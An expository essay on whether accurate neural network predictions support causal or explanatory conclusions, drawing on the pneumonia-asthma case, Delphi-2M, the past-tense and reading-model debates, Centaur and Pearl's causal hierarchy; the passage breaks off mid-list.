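# Whether accurate neural network predictions justify causal or explanatory conclusions

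## Prediction, causation and explanation in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a patient's medical record, into an output, such as the patient's chance of dying. It consists of many simple connected units, so cognitive scientists call it a connectionist system. Such networks recognise faces in photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and power chatbots.

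A neural network can predict an outcome very well even when nobody, including its builders, knows what it relies on. Philosophers, statisticians and the people who have to decide whether to use such a network disagree about what its accuracy justifies concluding. Good predictions are evidence that the next prediction will be good too. It is much less clear whether they are evidence about causes, or about what would happen if somebody intervened.

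### How a network learns, and how researchers measure its accuracy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* describes a neural network as a set of units joined by weighted connections. Input units hold numbers that stand for features of a case, such as a patient's age and heart rate. Output units hold the answer, and one or more layers of hidden units lie between the two. Each weight is a positive or negative number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It then usually adjusts the total in some simple way, such as squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. All the units do much the same calculation, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

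A network's weights start out random. The training procedure takes an example with a known answer, compares the network's output with that answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. These shifts are usually calculated by backpropagation. Over many repetitions the errors shrink. The only criterion is a smaller error, so any set of weights that achieves one is acceptable, whatever features of the examples it uses.

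Low error on the training examples proves little by itself. Large networks can memorise the right answer to every item in a large dataset, even when the answers were assigned at random, and a network that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones. Researchers therefore train on part of their data and measure accuracy only on the rest, called the held-out data. The held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, such as the same hospitals and years, with records kept in the same way.

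### A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each, from age and blood pressure to signs on a chest X-ray. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

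The percentage of correct predictions would be misleading here because about 11% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everybody would be right 89% of the time. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On a second dataset they reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, their lead was only about 0.02.

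The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients after a less accurate program in the same study, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the care that lowered it.

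The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they could not find out what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern but held it in a single visible weight that anyone could change. Nobody saw the pattern inside the networks. The team reasonably inferred that it was there because a weaker method had found it.

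### Six conclusions from one score

Suppose a hospital manager learns that a network of this kind has an AUC of 0.86 on held-out patients. The manager might conclude any of the following:

1. The network will do about as well on further patients from the same source.
2. It will stay accurate when conditions change, for instance at another hospital or ten years later.
3. It will serve for a new task, such as predicting how long patients will stay.
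4. Its scores show what would happen if doctors treated patients differently.
5. Its success shows why some patients die and others recover.
6. Its success shows how the network arrives at its scores.

The held-out test directly supports only the claim about further patients from the same source. The test patients, whose data were not used to train the network, represent other patients who arrive in the same way, much as respondents to an opinion poll represent a wider population. Even this claim requires a reasonably large sample that the designers did not also use to tune the model.

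If conditions differ between training and use, a network's accuracy has been measured on the wrong population. Such a difference, called a distribution shift, may be in the patients, the treatments or merely the way clerks enter diagnoses. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, observe that models with impressive accuracy under training conditions often fail in spectacular or unexpected ways in real use. Justifying confidence in a model after a shift requires testing it under the changed conditions.

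Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Their network, Delphi-2M, adapts the design behind chatbots to medical histories and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. They trained it on 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a British research cohort. On 100,639 other volunteers, the AUC averaged about 0.76 across diseases, but this may be slightly too high because the team also used this group to tune the model. On diagnoses from a later period, at least a year after the last record the network received, the average was 0.69. The team then applied the network, without retraining, to 1.93 million Danes and obtained 0.67.

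Part of the fall from 0.76 to 0.69 occurs because a diagnosis a year or more away is harder to predict than the next one on the record. The fairer comparison is between 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark. That loss is small, especially since the Danish records lacked the information on smoking, drinking and body weight that the British ones contained. Delphi-2M therefore performed well despite the shift, but nobody could have known this in advance from the score of 0.76. The Danish result is also weaker evidence about countries whose health services resemble Britain's less than Denmark's does.

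*Transfer* is the wider term for success under changed conditions or on a task other than the one used in training. A new task needs its own test. Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M to predict a person's next diagnosis and when it would occur. They also wanted it to generate artificial patient histories that other researchers could study without handling private records, so they trained a second network on artificial histories alone and tested it on real people. It reached an average AUC of 0.74, close to the original's. This is good evidence of transfer, though to a closely related task, since Delphi-2M generates a history by making one prediction after another.

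An intervention sets a variable from outside, whereas a prediction takes it as observed. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes the outcome we should expect for a person as things stand from the outcome we should expect if we intervened. A textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), gives the example of boxers, who typically do not wear glasses. Boxing therefore reliably predicts decent eyesight, but boxing lessons will not improve anyone's vision. People sent to lessons because they see badly are no longer a sample of the population in which the correlation held, so accuracy on the held-out test no longer guarantees accurate predictions for them.

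In the pneumonia case, the intervention was withholding hospital care from asthmatics, and the records contained few examples of that. A randomised experiment would provide the most direct extra evidence, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising or otherwise altering care just to collect better data is usually unethical. The alternative is to make assumptions about what causes what, using formal causal models to determine which assumptions are enough. None of this makes the prediction wrong. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) described a pneumonia model with the asthma pattern as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know how patients will fare under the care they will actually receive.

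It is possible to know what an intervention would do without knowing why. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law predicts well even when an experimenter changes one of these quantities, but it does not specify the mechanism. An explanation in the fuller sense describes the process that produces the outcome, and the evidence for it comes from testing claims about that process. Intensive care explained the asthma pattern, but treatment was not among the 46 recorded features, so more accurate predictions from those features would not have revealed it.

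*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives a practical reason to want an account of the process as well as a forecast. Checking a model's outputs against what happens may be enough where people can do it. But an untried intervention has no results to check against, so people have to judge whether the output is believable mainly from an account of the mechanism.

Two networks can get the same score using different features, and one of them may depend on a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer only in data like the training data. To tell the networks apart, researchers have to examine their workings, for example by altering an input or some of the internal activity and recording how the output changes.

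### Explaining the network and explaining the world

People often confuse the last two conclusions because the word "explanation" covers both. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate two reasons for analysing a trained model. An auditor wants to know whether the model itself has faults and whether it complies with the law, while a scientist wants to use the model to learn about the phenomenon it represents. They complain that much research on explanation methods does not make clear which purpose a given method serves.

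One worked example concerns school grades in Portugal, on a scale from 0 to 20. A researcher first fits a straight line that predicts a student's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese. The slope of 0.77 means that students who score one point higher in Portuguese score, on average, about three quarters of a point higher in mathematics. She then trains a neural network on all the available information about the students, and the average squared error on held-out students falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that gain must come from the extra information rather than from the network itself. But no single number in the network can be interpreted on its own, because a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

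Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network can still be useful to her. A sufficiently accurate network, taken as a whole, approximates the average mathematics grade to expect from students with given characteristics. By averaging its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade, she can estimate how the two grades are related and how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate is reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and poor outside that range, where she has data on few students. Accuracy therefore helps to support a conclusion about the world, but only that the two grades are associated. She would need further assumptions to infer whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise anyone's mathematics grade.

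Delphi-2M shows how a correct account of a network can mislead about people. The network predicts septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, at eight times the rate for people whose history includes any other hospital record. This describes the network correctly but is doubtful as a medical claim, because hospitals supply 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses in the data and many participants' hospital records were missing altogether. Part of what the network learned was therefore whose hospital records the Biobank had. Shmatko and colleagues allow that some such links may reflect real patterns of illness and consider others artefacts of how the data were assembled.

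*FADO* (2026) makes the same distinction for individual features. It counts a feature as predictive if it scores high on a standard measure of importance to the model's output, and as causal if changing it would change the outcome. A feature can be predictive without being causal. For example, a barometer reading helps predict the weather, but changing the reading would not change the weather.

### Opacity to the user and to the designer

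People who call a network a "black box" may mean that it is opaque to them or that it is opaque to everyone. A doctor who uses a commercial risk score may have no access to the model because the vendor keeps it secret, or may lack the training to understand it. Disclosure could solve the first problem and instruction the second. Designers face neither problem. The team behind Delphi-2M can look up each of its 2.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and repeat any calculation. But designers commonly lack a description of all that arithmetic in terms a person can reason with, and Beisbart (2026) counts the shortage of informative higher-level descriptions among the causes of opacity. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, treats opacity as relative to the context and to the user's purposes and characteristics, so the same model may be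 clear enough for one person's job and not for another's.

The pneumonia networks stayed out of the clinic because they were opaque even to their designers. The researchers owned the models and the data, so more disclosure would not have helped them.

Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, distinguishes an external problem, how well someone has validated the model against the world, from an internal one, how transparent its workings are. She argues that the more serious the consequences of being wrong, the higher the standard for both. On this view, an opaque network might be good enough for studying one phenomenon but not another, even with the same accuracy.

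### The case for optimism

There is a serious argument for drawing explanatory conclusions from accurate predictions. If a network does well on thousands of cases it has never seen, it must have captured something real, because it cannot have memorised them and luck on that scale is not credible. The usual example is AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has produced structures for more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are highly accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing the next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation, and that one could perhaps even say the network provides an understanding of how proteins fold.

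The argument is right that an accurate network has found something real, but accuracy doesn't show which regularity it has found. The asthma pattern was real too. It reflected the patients together with the care they received, and it would have held for any number of further patients from the same hospitals. A regularity like this may hold only until someone acts on it.

Accurate predictions in varied conditions strengthen the argument, because a regularity that comes from one hospital's habits or one country's filing system should not hold elsewhere. Delphi-2M lost little accuracy in Denmark, so Shmatko and colleagues infer that many of the patterns it learned probably reflect how diseases really develop and accumulate. They also caution against treating those patterns as causes that doctors could act on to change a patient's future health.

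## Does a network that reproduces human behaviour explain it?

Psychologists were debating what a successful network explains long before the question arose in hospitals. In the 1980s, some of them began training networks to do things that people do, such as forming past tenses or reading aloud, and comparing the networks' mistakes with human ones. They already knew how people behaved, and they hoped to learn what mental process produced that behaviour by building a network with the same successes and errors.

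### Learning the past tense

Children learning English use only a few past-tense forms at first, mostly of common irregular verbs, such as "came" and "went", and they usually get them right. Later they start adding *-ed* to new verbs, even invented ones, so a child taught the made-up verb "rick" will say that somebody "ricked". Around the same time they begin to make mistakes with irregular verbs they used to get right, and say "comed" or "camed". Their accuracy on these verbs eventually recovers, so psychologists call the pattern U-shaped learning. Many took it as evidence that the child has discovered a rule, "add *-ed*", and at first applies it too widely.

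Rumelhart and McClelland proposed a different explanation in their 1986 chapter, *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They agreed that rules describe how people speak, but doubted that the mind contains those rules. They used a honeycomb as a comparison. A rule can describe its regular structure, but the structure comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, and the rule isn't stated anywhere in that process.

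Their network had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. Each input unit stood for a combination of three sound features in the verb's stem. One, for example, switched on for any vowel between two consonants of the type that includes *k* and *m*, as in "came". The output units stood for the same combinations in the past tense. The network learned by making small corrections to its weights, using pairs of stems and correct past tenses.

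Rumelhart and McClelland used 506 verbs. They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes through the list. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes. They kept 86 rarer verbs for testing.

The network did well on the first ten verbs. When the other 410 were added, its performance on the common irregular verbs dropped, and for about twenty rounds of training it favoured forms like "gived" over the correct ones. Its performance then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 training verbs. On the 86 new verbs it got more than 90% of the sound features right. It produced "wept" from "weep" and "clung" from "cling", but also "weeped" and "clinged".

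Rumelhart and McClelland found that the network's errors also resembled children's in detail. Preschool children often leave a verb unchanged if it already ends in *t* or *d*, and so did the network. Older children make more errors like "wented" relative to errors like "goed", and the network's errors shifted in the same direction. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, or even that there are any.

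### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988 Pinker and Prince published a long reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, in which they tested the model and praised it for being precise enough to test.

Both sides used the same results for the new verbs but counted them differently. The network could give several answers to one verb, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and Rumelhart and McClelland ignored any answer below 0.2. Of the 72 regular verbs in the test, 48 got only the correct past tense. Another 12 got both the correct form and a wrong one, such as "mailed" and "membled" for "mail". Six got only wrong forms, and six, including "soak" and "glare", got no answer. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore reported 60 successes among the 66 verbs that got an answer, while Pinker and Prince reported 24 failures among all 72.

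Rumelhart and McClelland defended the result by noting that young children also make mistakes. In one classic experiment, children gave the regular past tense for invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that children grow into adults who can always produce the past tense of "soak". Pinker and Prince's stricter count seems fairer for a fully trained network, since it had gone through 336 regular verbs at least 190 times each.

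More training would not have fixed some of the network's failures. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so the network received the same input for both and could not produce "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other. Speakers do this easily because they treat the two as different words.

The most damaging objection concerned the U-shaped curve, where the network had seemed to match children best. The network's performance fell exactly when the researchers changed the list of verbs. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first list and about 80% of the second, and the many new regular verbs disrupted what the network had learned about the irregular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this change was more abrupt than the one children experience, but argued that children learn the most common verbs first and that their vocabulary then grows very rapidly.

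Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, and the proportion did not rise before the errors began. Plural nouns were further evidence, because most common English nouns have regular plurals and so no child goes from a mostly irregular vocabulary of nouns to a mostly regular one. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots". Something else must produce the dip in children's accuracy. Pinker and Prince suggested that a child first memorises "go" and "went" separately and only later realises that they are forms of the same verb.

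The network's dip is also deeper than the children's. Children make these errors in a median of only 2.5% of their irregular past tenses, and the errors don't outnumber the correct forms at any stage. In the network, the wrong forms were stronger than the right ones for about twenty rounds.

Pinker and Prince also complained that Rumelhart and McClelland had compared the network's overall output with children's without working out which features of the network were responsible for the similarities. They sketched a rule-learning system to show why this mattered. The system would compare pairs such as "speak" and "spoke", guess a rule from each, strengthen a rule every time another verb fitted it, and let the rules compete whenever it needed a past tense. It too would over-apply *-ed* for a while. It would do so because it is sensitive to how many verbs follow a pattern and because patterns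 compete, and a system can have both features whether or not it is a network.

In *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron*, Plunkett and Marchman obtained U-shaped learning from a network with a hidden layer, without a sudden change in the vocabulary. Taatgen and Anderson (2002) tried to reproduce the same curve with a model that acquires an explicit rule. If networks and rule-learners can both produce the curve, we cannot tell from the curve which of them a child resembles.

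Cases where the two theories make different predictions are more useful. People add *-ed* to an odd invented verb like "ploamph" as readily as to an ordinary-sounding one like "plip". Whether the 1986 network did so depended heavily on how closely the new verb resembled verbs it had been trained on. This difference counts against that network and favours a rule that applies to any verb. McClelland and Patterson later used the same strategy against the rule theory. They reasoned that a uniform rule should apply regardless of a verb's sound, meaning or frequency, and that a child should acquire it suddenly. They argued that the evidence goes against these predictions, for instance because children come to use the ending gradually.

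When a network fails, its defenders can always answer that a better one would succeed. Prince and Pinker (1988) thought this answer replaces a particular kind of network, whose predictions can turn out false, with networks in general, which can learn practically anything. The explanation then has to come from whatever rules a given network happens to implement. In a longer letter, Pinker and Prince denied ever claiming that networks could not learn the past tense, and said they were asking which theory is true of people.

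Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the debate after 25 years and found no clear winner. By then, the idea that children learn a great deal from the statistics of the language around them had spread throughout the field, regardless of what happened to the original model.

### Reading words aloud

The next well-known test case was reading aloud. According to the standard theory, people use rules to turn letters into sounds, which lets them pronounce invented words, and look up whole words in memory, which lets them pronounce words like "yacht" and "colonel". In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland replaced both mechanisms with one network, trained on 2,897 one-syllable English words. It contained no list of words and no pronunciation rules.

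The network pronounced nearly all its training words correctly, including the exceptions. It also reproduced the finding that irregular spelling slows human readers mainly when the word is rare. But it was much worse than people at pronouncing invented words, an ability the letter-to-sound rules were supposed to explain.

This may have happened because no single learned process can perform the task, in which case the standard theory was right, or because of how this network coded letters and sounds. Like the past-tense model, it represented them in groups of three, so what it learned about a letter in one context did not carry over well to the same letter in another.

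In 1996, David Plaut and colleagues changed the coding but kept the single learned process, and their networks read invented words about as well as people do. The poor performance in 1989 had therefore come from the coding, not from the absence of rules. However, the researchers had built some knowledge of English spelling into the new code by hand, for example that *th* often works as a unit. Still, by changing one feature at a time, they learned something about the theory that they could not have learned from the 1989 scores alone.

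### McCloskey's argument

In between, McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, had used the reading model to make a general point about what networks can contribute to psychology. His argument has three steps:

1. A theory of how people do something must state which features of the system produce the behaviour.
2. A trained network can match the behaviour although nobody is able to state which of its features are responsible.
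3. Such a network is therefore not yet a theory, though studying it may help somebody to develop one.

He compared networks to the animals that biologists study to learn about people. A rat is simpler than a person, and researchers can do experiments on it that they could not do on people, but nobody thinks it is a theory of human memory.

Some philosophers, called instrumentalists, regard the unobservable things in a scientific theory as convenient fictions that are worth keeping as long as they improve its predictions. An instrumentalist could be content with a network that predicts well, even if nobody has identified the features responsible. Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, thinks that most research psychologists are not instrumentalists, even if few have considered the alternatives. There is also a practical reason to agree with McCloskey that a theory must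 identify those features. Once Pinker and Prince had identified the change of verb list as the cause of the network's dip, they could work out what to expect of children's vocabularies and of plural nouns, and then check, whereas they would not have known to look there from the curve alone.

It is harder to say what sort of features a theory must identify. Green (1998) looked for them among a network's individual units. He argued that in an ordinary theory, each unobservable entity is included to explain something specific. Mendel postulated a gene because it accounted for a particular trait. A computer model of grammar has a rule for attaching nouns because its sentences would be ungrammatical without it. But if someone asks why a network contains unit 123, the answer is probably "No reason in particular." Nobody would conclude from the success of a network with 326 units that the mind has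 326 corresponding parts, since 325 or 350 units would probably have worked as well.

Green illustrated the problem with an imaginary historian who trains a network to predict the outcome of political uprisings. Its inputs describe the economy, public morale and the popular ideas of the time, and between the inputs and the outputs are 72 hidden units that stand for nothing in particular. The network predicts very well, but Green concludes that the historian has not learned very much about revolution. This seems right, though a little harsh. If the network also did well on uprisings left out of its training, the historian would have learned that the conditions on his list carry enough information to predict the outcome, which would surprise many historians, but he still would not know how those conditions lead to revolution.

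The only solution Green could see was to treat networks as literal models of the brain, with units standing for neurons. Modellers would then have to keep to what is known about neurons, and he doubted they would want to. In most networks, for example, one unit can excite some of its neighbours and inhibit others, which few neurons in mammals do.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green was looking for the theory in the wrong place, because theories "are put forward by scientists, not by models." The scientist's theory is in the article about the network, and it consists of claims about how networks of a certain kind behave. For the reading model, one claim was that a single process handles regular, irregular and invented words. That claim does not mention unit 123, and removing the unit would not refute it.

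Goldsmith drew on Seidenberg's (1993) earlier reply to this kind of criticism, in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*. Seidenberg distinguished descriptive theories, which summarise a set of findings and predict more of the same kind, from explanatory ones, which derive the findings from a few general principles supported by independent reasons. A researcher can use a network merely as a statistical tool for describing data. But Seidenberg thought that if the same principles of learning account for reading, verbs and the effects of brain damage, they begin to explain all three. This breadth gives the principles some support, but less than it would if rule-based theories with graded strengths and competition could not have the same breadth.

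The other doubtful step in McCloskey's argument is the claim that nobody can state which features of a trained network are responsible for its behaviour. This was often true when a network was new, but later work can change that. Goldsmith describes a 1993 study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which patients make both visual errors and errors of meaning. An earlier network had produced the same mixture of errors when damaged. Plaut and Shallice damaged versions with different layouts, training procedures and methods of scoring, and found that the mixture hardly depended on any of these details. In all the versions, the units had learned to settle into stable patterns of activity that corresponded to the meanings of words, so a slightly wrong starting point still led to a familiar meaning. This identifies a responsible feature,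 as McCloskey required, and the feature belongs to the network as a whole. Goldsmith also mentions other techniques, including early analyses of hidden units.

So McCloskey and Goldsmith disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Both see a trained network as something to study, and a theory as what a scientist says after studying it. They differ about how much scientists had learned by the 1990s. Green's position is further from theirs, and he defended it again in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001). He argued that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data, so a network's correct responses give us no reason to believe that it produces them in the way a mind does. This is a correct objection to relying on matching responses alone, but it has less force against the deep dyslexia work, where the researchers compared many networks to see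 which differences mattered.

### Centaur

The dispute returned on a much larger scale with a model called Centaur. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a dataset they called Psych-101. The dataset contains 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people. Centaur receives the instructions for an experiment and a record of what a participant has seen and done so far, and predicts what the participant will choose next.

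Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of the training data. It predicted their choices better than the original language model did, and in almost every experiment better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for that task. The team then replaced a story about spaceships with one about flying carpets, added a third option to a gambling task that had two in the training data, and tried logical reasoning problems of a kind that Psych-101 did not include. Centaur still predicted people's choices well. The team called it the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

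Green had suspected that networks succeed because they have so many adjustable parameters. Centaur has about 70 billion, while a typical psychological model has a handful. The simplest version of this suspicion is that Centaur merely memorised its data, and the held-out tests are evidence against that. The altered tasks are stronger evidence because they show that Centaur's accuracy does not depend entirely on the wording of the original experiments. But all these tests measure how well Centaur predicts choices, and its critics mostly accept that it predicts them well.

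*Not Even Wrong* (2025) accuses the Centaur team of a category error. It argues that a model able to predict human behaviour in any domain is a unified model of behaviour, but that a unified model of cognition must also propose the mechanisms that produce the behaviour, and Centaur proposes none. The same method could also model data from any domain, including data that did not come from people. This objection is close to Prince and Pinker's earlier point about devices that can learn anything. It is not decisive by itself, because a method that could fit many things may still have found something specific to human beings when it was trained on human choices. Researchers would then have to identify and describe what it found.

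*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that the team's claim relies on functionalism, which Centaur's supporters assume without defending. Functionalism is roughly the view that what makes a process mental is what it does, not what it is made of. A functionalist might therefore regard Centaur as human-like because it responds as people do. But if researchers compare only outputs, a system that thinks and one that does not can get the same score. Pointing out that Centaur and the brain are both neural networks does not help, because present-day networks differ from brains in fundamental ways.

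One way to test a model beyond its outputs on the original tasks is to change something that would certainly change what people do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several tasks, or replaced them with an order to give the same answer every time, which a person would obey. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices, in some tasks better than the specialised models did, although its predictions were generally best with the original instructions. It seems to rely partly on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. People's choices do contain such patterns, so this is a good way to predict them, but it is not how a participant decides what to do.

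The *Nature* version of the Centaur paper also offers something like a reply to the complaint about mechanisms, since it uses the model to build a theory that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. The team used another language model to generate a strategy that participants might be following, which was to pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. The team turned this into a simple model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the simple model did not. These cases suggested that people weigh the number of positive ratings and the best expert's rating together, and a simple model revised to do this predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

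This is nearly the role McCloskey had in mind for networks. Centaur's accuracy showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable and where the simple model fell short. The revised simple model was the explanation, and it would need testing on new participants like any other psychological hypothesis.

### Networks as models of human vision

Networks trained to name the objects in photographs are very accurate, and they also predict people's mistakes and activity in the brain's visual areas better than other models do. Many vision scientists therefore describe them as the best models of human vision. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2023) argues that these comparisons do not test which features of an image produce the accurate predictions. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture are correlated, so a network that relies on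 texture can predict the responses of a person who relies on shape.

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to use experiments that change one property of an image, such as its shape, and keep the others the same, as psychologists have done for a century. They argue that networks account for almost none of the findings from such experiments.

Tal Golan and colleagues defended the networks in a commentary titled *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. They argue that when a particular network fails one of these experiments, the failure counts against that network, and researchers should respond by building another with a different structure, training images or task. This is a reasonable way to do science, and researchers repaired the reading model in the same way. It also means that when a network passes, the result counts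 in favour of that network, and its makers still have to find out which of its features produced the result.

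## Why accurate prediction does not settle what causes what

A vision scientist can test which features a network depends on by altering the photographs, but someone studying what causes an outcome in the world often has only records of what happened without any intervention. There is a mathematical proof that accurate prediction from such records is not enough to establish causes, and it starts from an exact definition of a causal claim.

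### Seeing, doing and imagining

Statisticians and computer scientists often write causal claims as a structural causal model. The model has an equation for how each variable's value is produced by its causes and some unobserved factors, along with probabilities for the unobserved factors. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, describes these equations as a generalisation of those used by econometricians and social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s. Each equation works in only one direction, so if the equation for Y contains X, changing X can change Y, but changing Y does not change X. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal diagram.

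An intervention, written do(X = 1) using the do-operator, replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. So P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the chance that Y is 1 among cases where X happened to be 1, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the chance that Y is 1 when somebody sets X to 1.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) arranges causal questions on three levels, which Pearl called seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is how often people who take a certain drug recover. A question about doing is how many people would recover if everybody took the drug. A question about imagining is whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. A held-out test checks a network's answers to questions about seeing.

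### Two systems with the same data

In System A, X is the result of a fair coin toss, either 0 or 1. Y copies X with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. In System B, X always equals the result of a hidden fair coin toss, U, and Y copies U, not X, with probability 0.9.

The two systems look the same to anyone who only observes them. In both, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases and both 0 in another 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%. A network that learns to predict Y from X will be right 90% of the time in either system, and no other method can do better. Only the answers to the other questions differ between the systems.

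| Question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: how often is Y 1 when X is 1? | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Doing: how often is Y 1 if somebody sets X to 1? | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Imagining: X and Y were both 1. Would Y have been 1 if X had been 0? | No | Yes |

In System B, setting X by hand breaks its connection with the hidden coin, but Y still depends on the coin. A million more observations would not help, because they would only give more exact estimates of the same four percentages.

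Even experiments leave open some questions about what would have happened if X had been different. In System A, if X and Y are both 1, then Y must have copied X, so Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. Now suppose a third system makes two independent random draws in advance. The first determines Y if X is 1, and the second determines Y if X is 0. If the first draw has a 90% chance of giving 1 and the second has a 10% chance, every experiment on X will produce each result with the same probability as in System A. But after a round in which X and Y were both 1, there is a 10% chance that Y would have been 1 even if X had been 0.

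### The theorem about neural networks

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neural network may be able to represent the equations of the system that produced its data without being able to learn them. So although neural networks can approximate practically any function, we can't assume that a large enough network would usually find the right causes, or that the two coins are a rare exception.

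They defined a neural causal model, which is a structural causal model with a small neural network in place of each equation and random numbers in place of the unobserved factors. They showed that for any structural causal model without causal loops, whose observed variables each take a finite number of values, there is a neural causal model that gives the same answers at all three levels. They also extended a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues to networks, showing that matching the observed data perfectly almost never guarantees that a neural causal model will give the right answers about interventions.

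Here, "almost never" means that the systems in which observed data alone determine the effects of interventions have measure zero. Such systems can exist, but the probability of picking one at random is zero, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half. For nearly every system, some network fits the data perfectly but predicts the effect of an intervention incorrectly.

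The theorem allows that any particular network that fits the data could be right. One of them does give the right answer, but nothing in the data shows which one. Natural systems are also not chosen at random, so a system under study could be one of the exceptions. But any reason to believe that it is one would itself be an assumption about causes.

Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of diet and blood pressure. Of the 256 people in the study, 144 eat a lot of vegetables. High blood pressure affects 54 of these 144 and 78 of the other 112. Xia and colleagues built four networks that reproduce these figures exactly, then used each to calculate how common high blood pressure would be if everybody ate a lot of vegetables. The results were 21%, 37.5%, 52% and 65%. Since 52% of the population already has high blood pressure, two of the networks make the diet look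 beneficial, one makes it look useless and one makes it look harmful.

The range is wide because the data don't show how the 112 people who eat few vegetables would respond to eating more. The other 144 already follow the diet, so the intervention changes nothing for them. If none of the 112 had high blood pressure on the new diet, the total would be 54 people out of 256, or 21%. If all of them did, it would be 166, or 65%.

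### What a causal diagram adds

A causal diagram narrows the range by ruling out some of the networks. The missing arrows are its strongest assumptions, because each one means that one variable has no direct effect on another. Suppose a doctor says that diet affects blood pressure, that blood pressure does not affect diet, and that some unrecorded factor may influence both. This rules out the network in which the diet is useless, because in that network blood pressure influences diet. The other three remain, so the answer could still be anything from 21% to 65%.

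Now suppose the researchers also record how much sodium people eat, and the doctor adds that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium and that the unrecorded factor does not affect sodium directly. The effect can then be calculated in three steps:

1. Among people who eat a lot of vegetables, 25% have a high sodium intake. Nothing unrecorded influences both diet and sodium, so this would also be the percentage if everybody changed diet.
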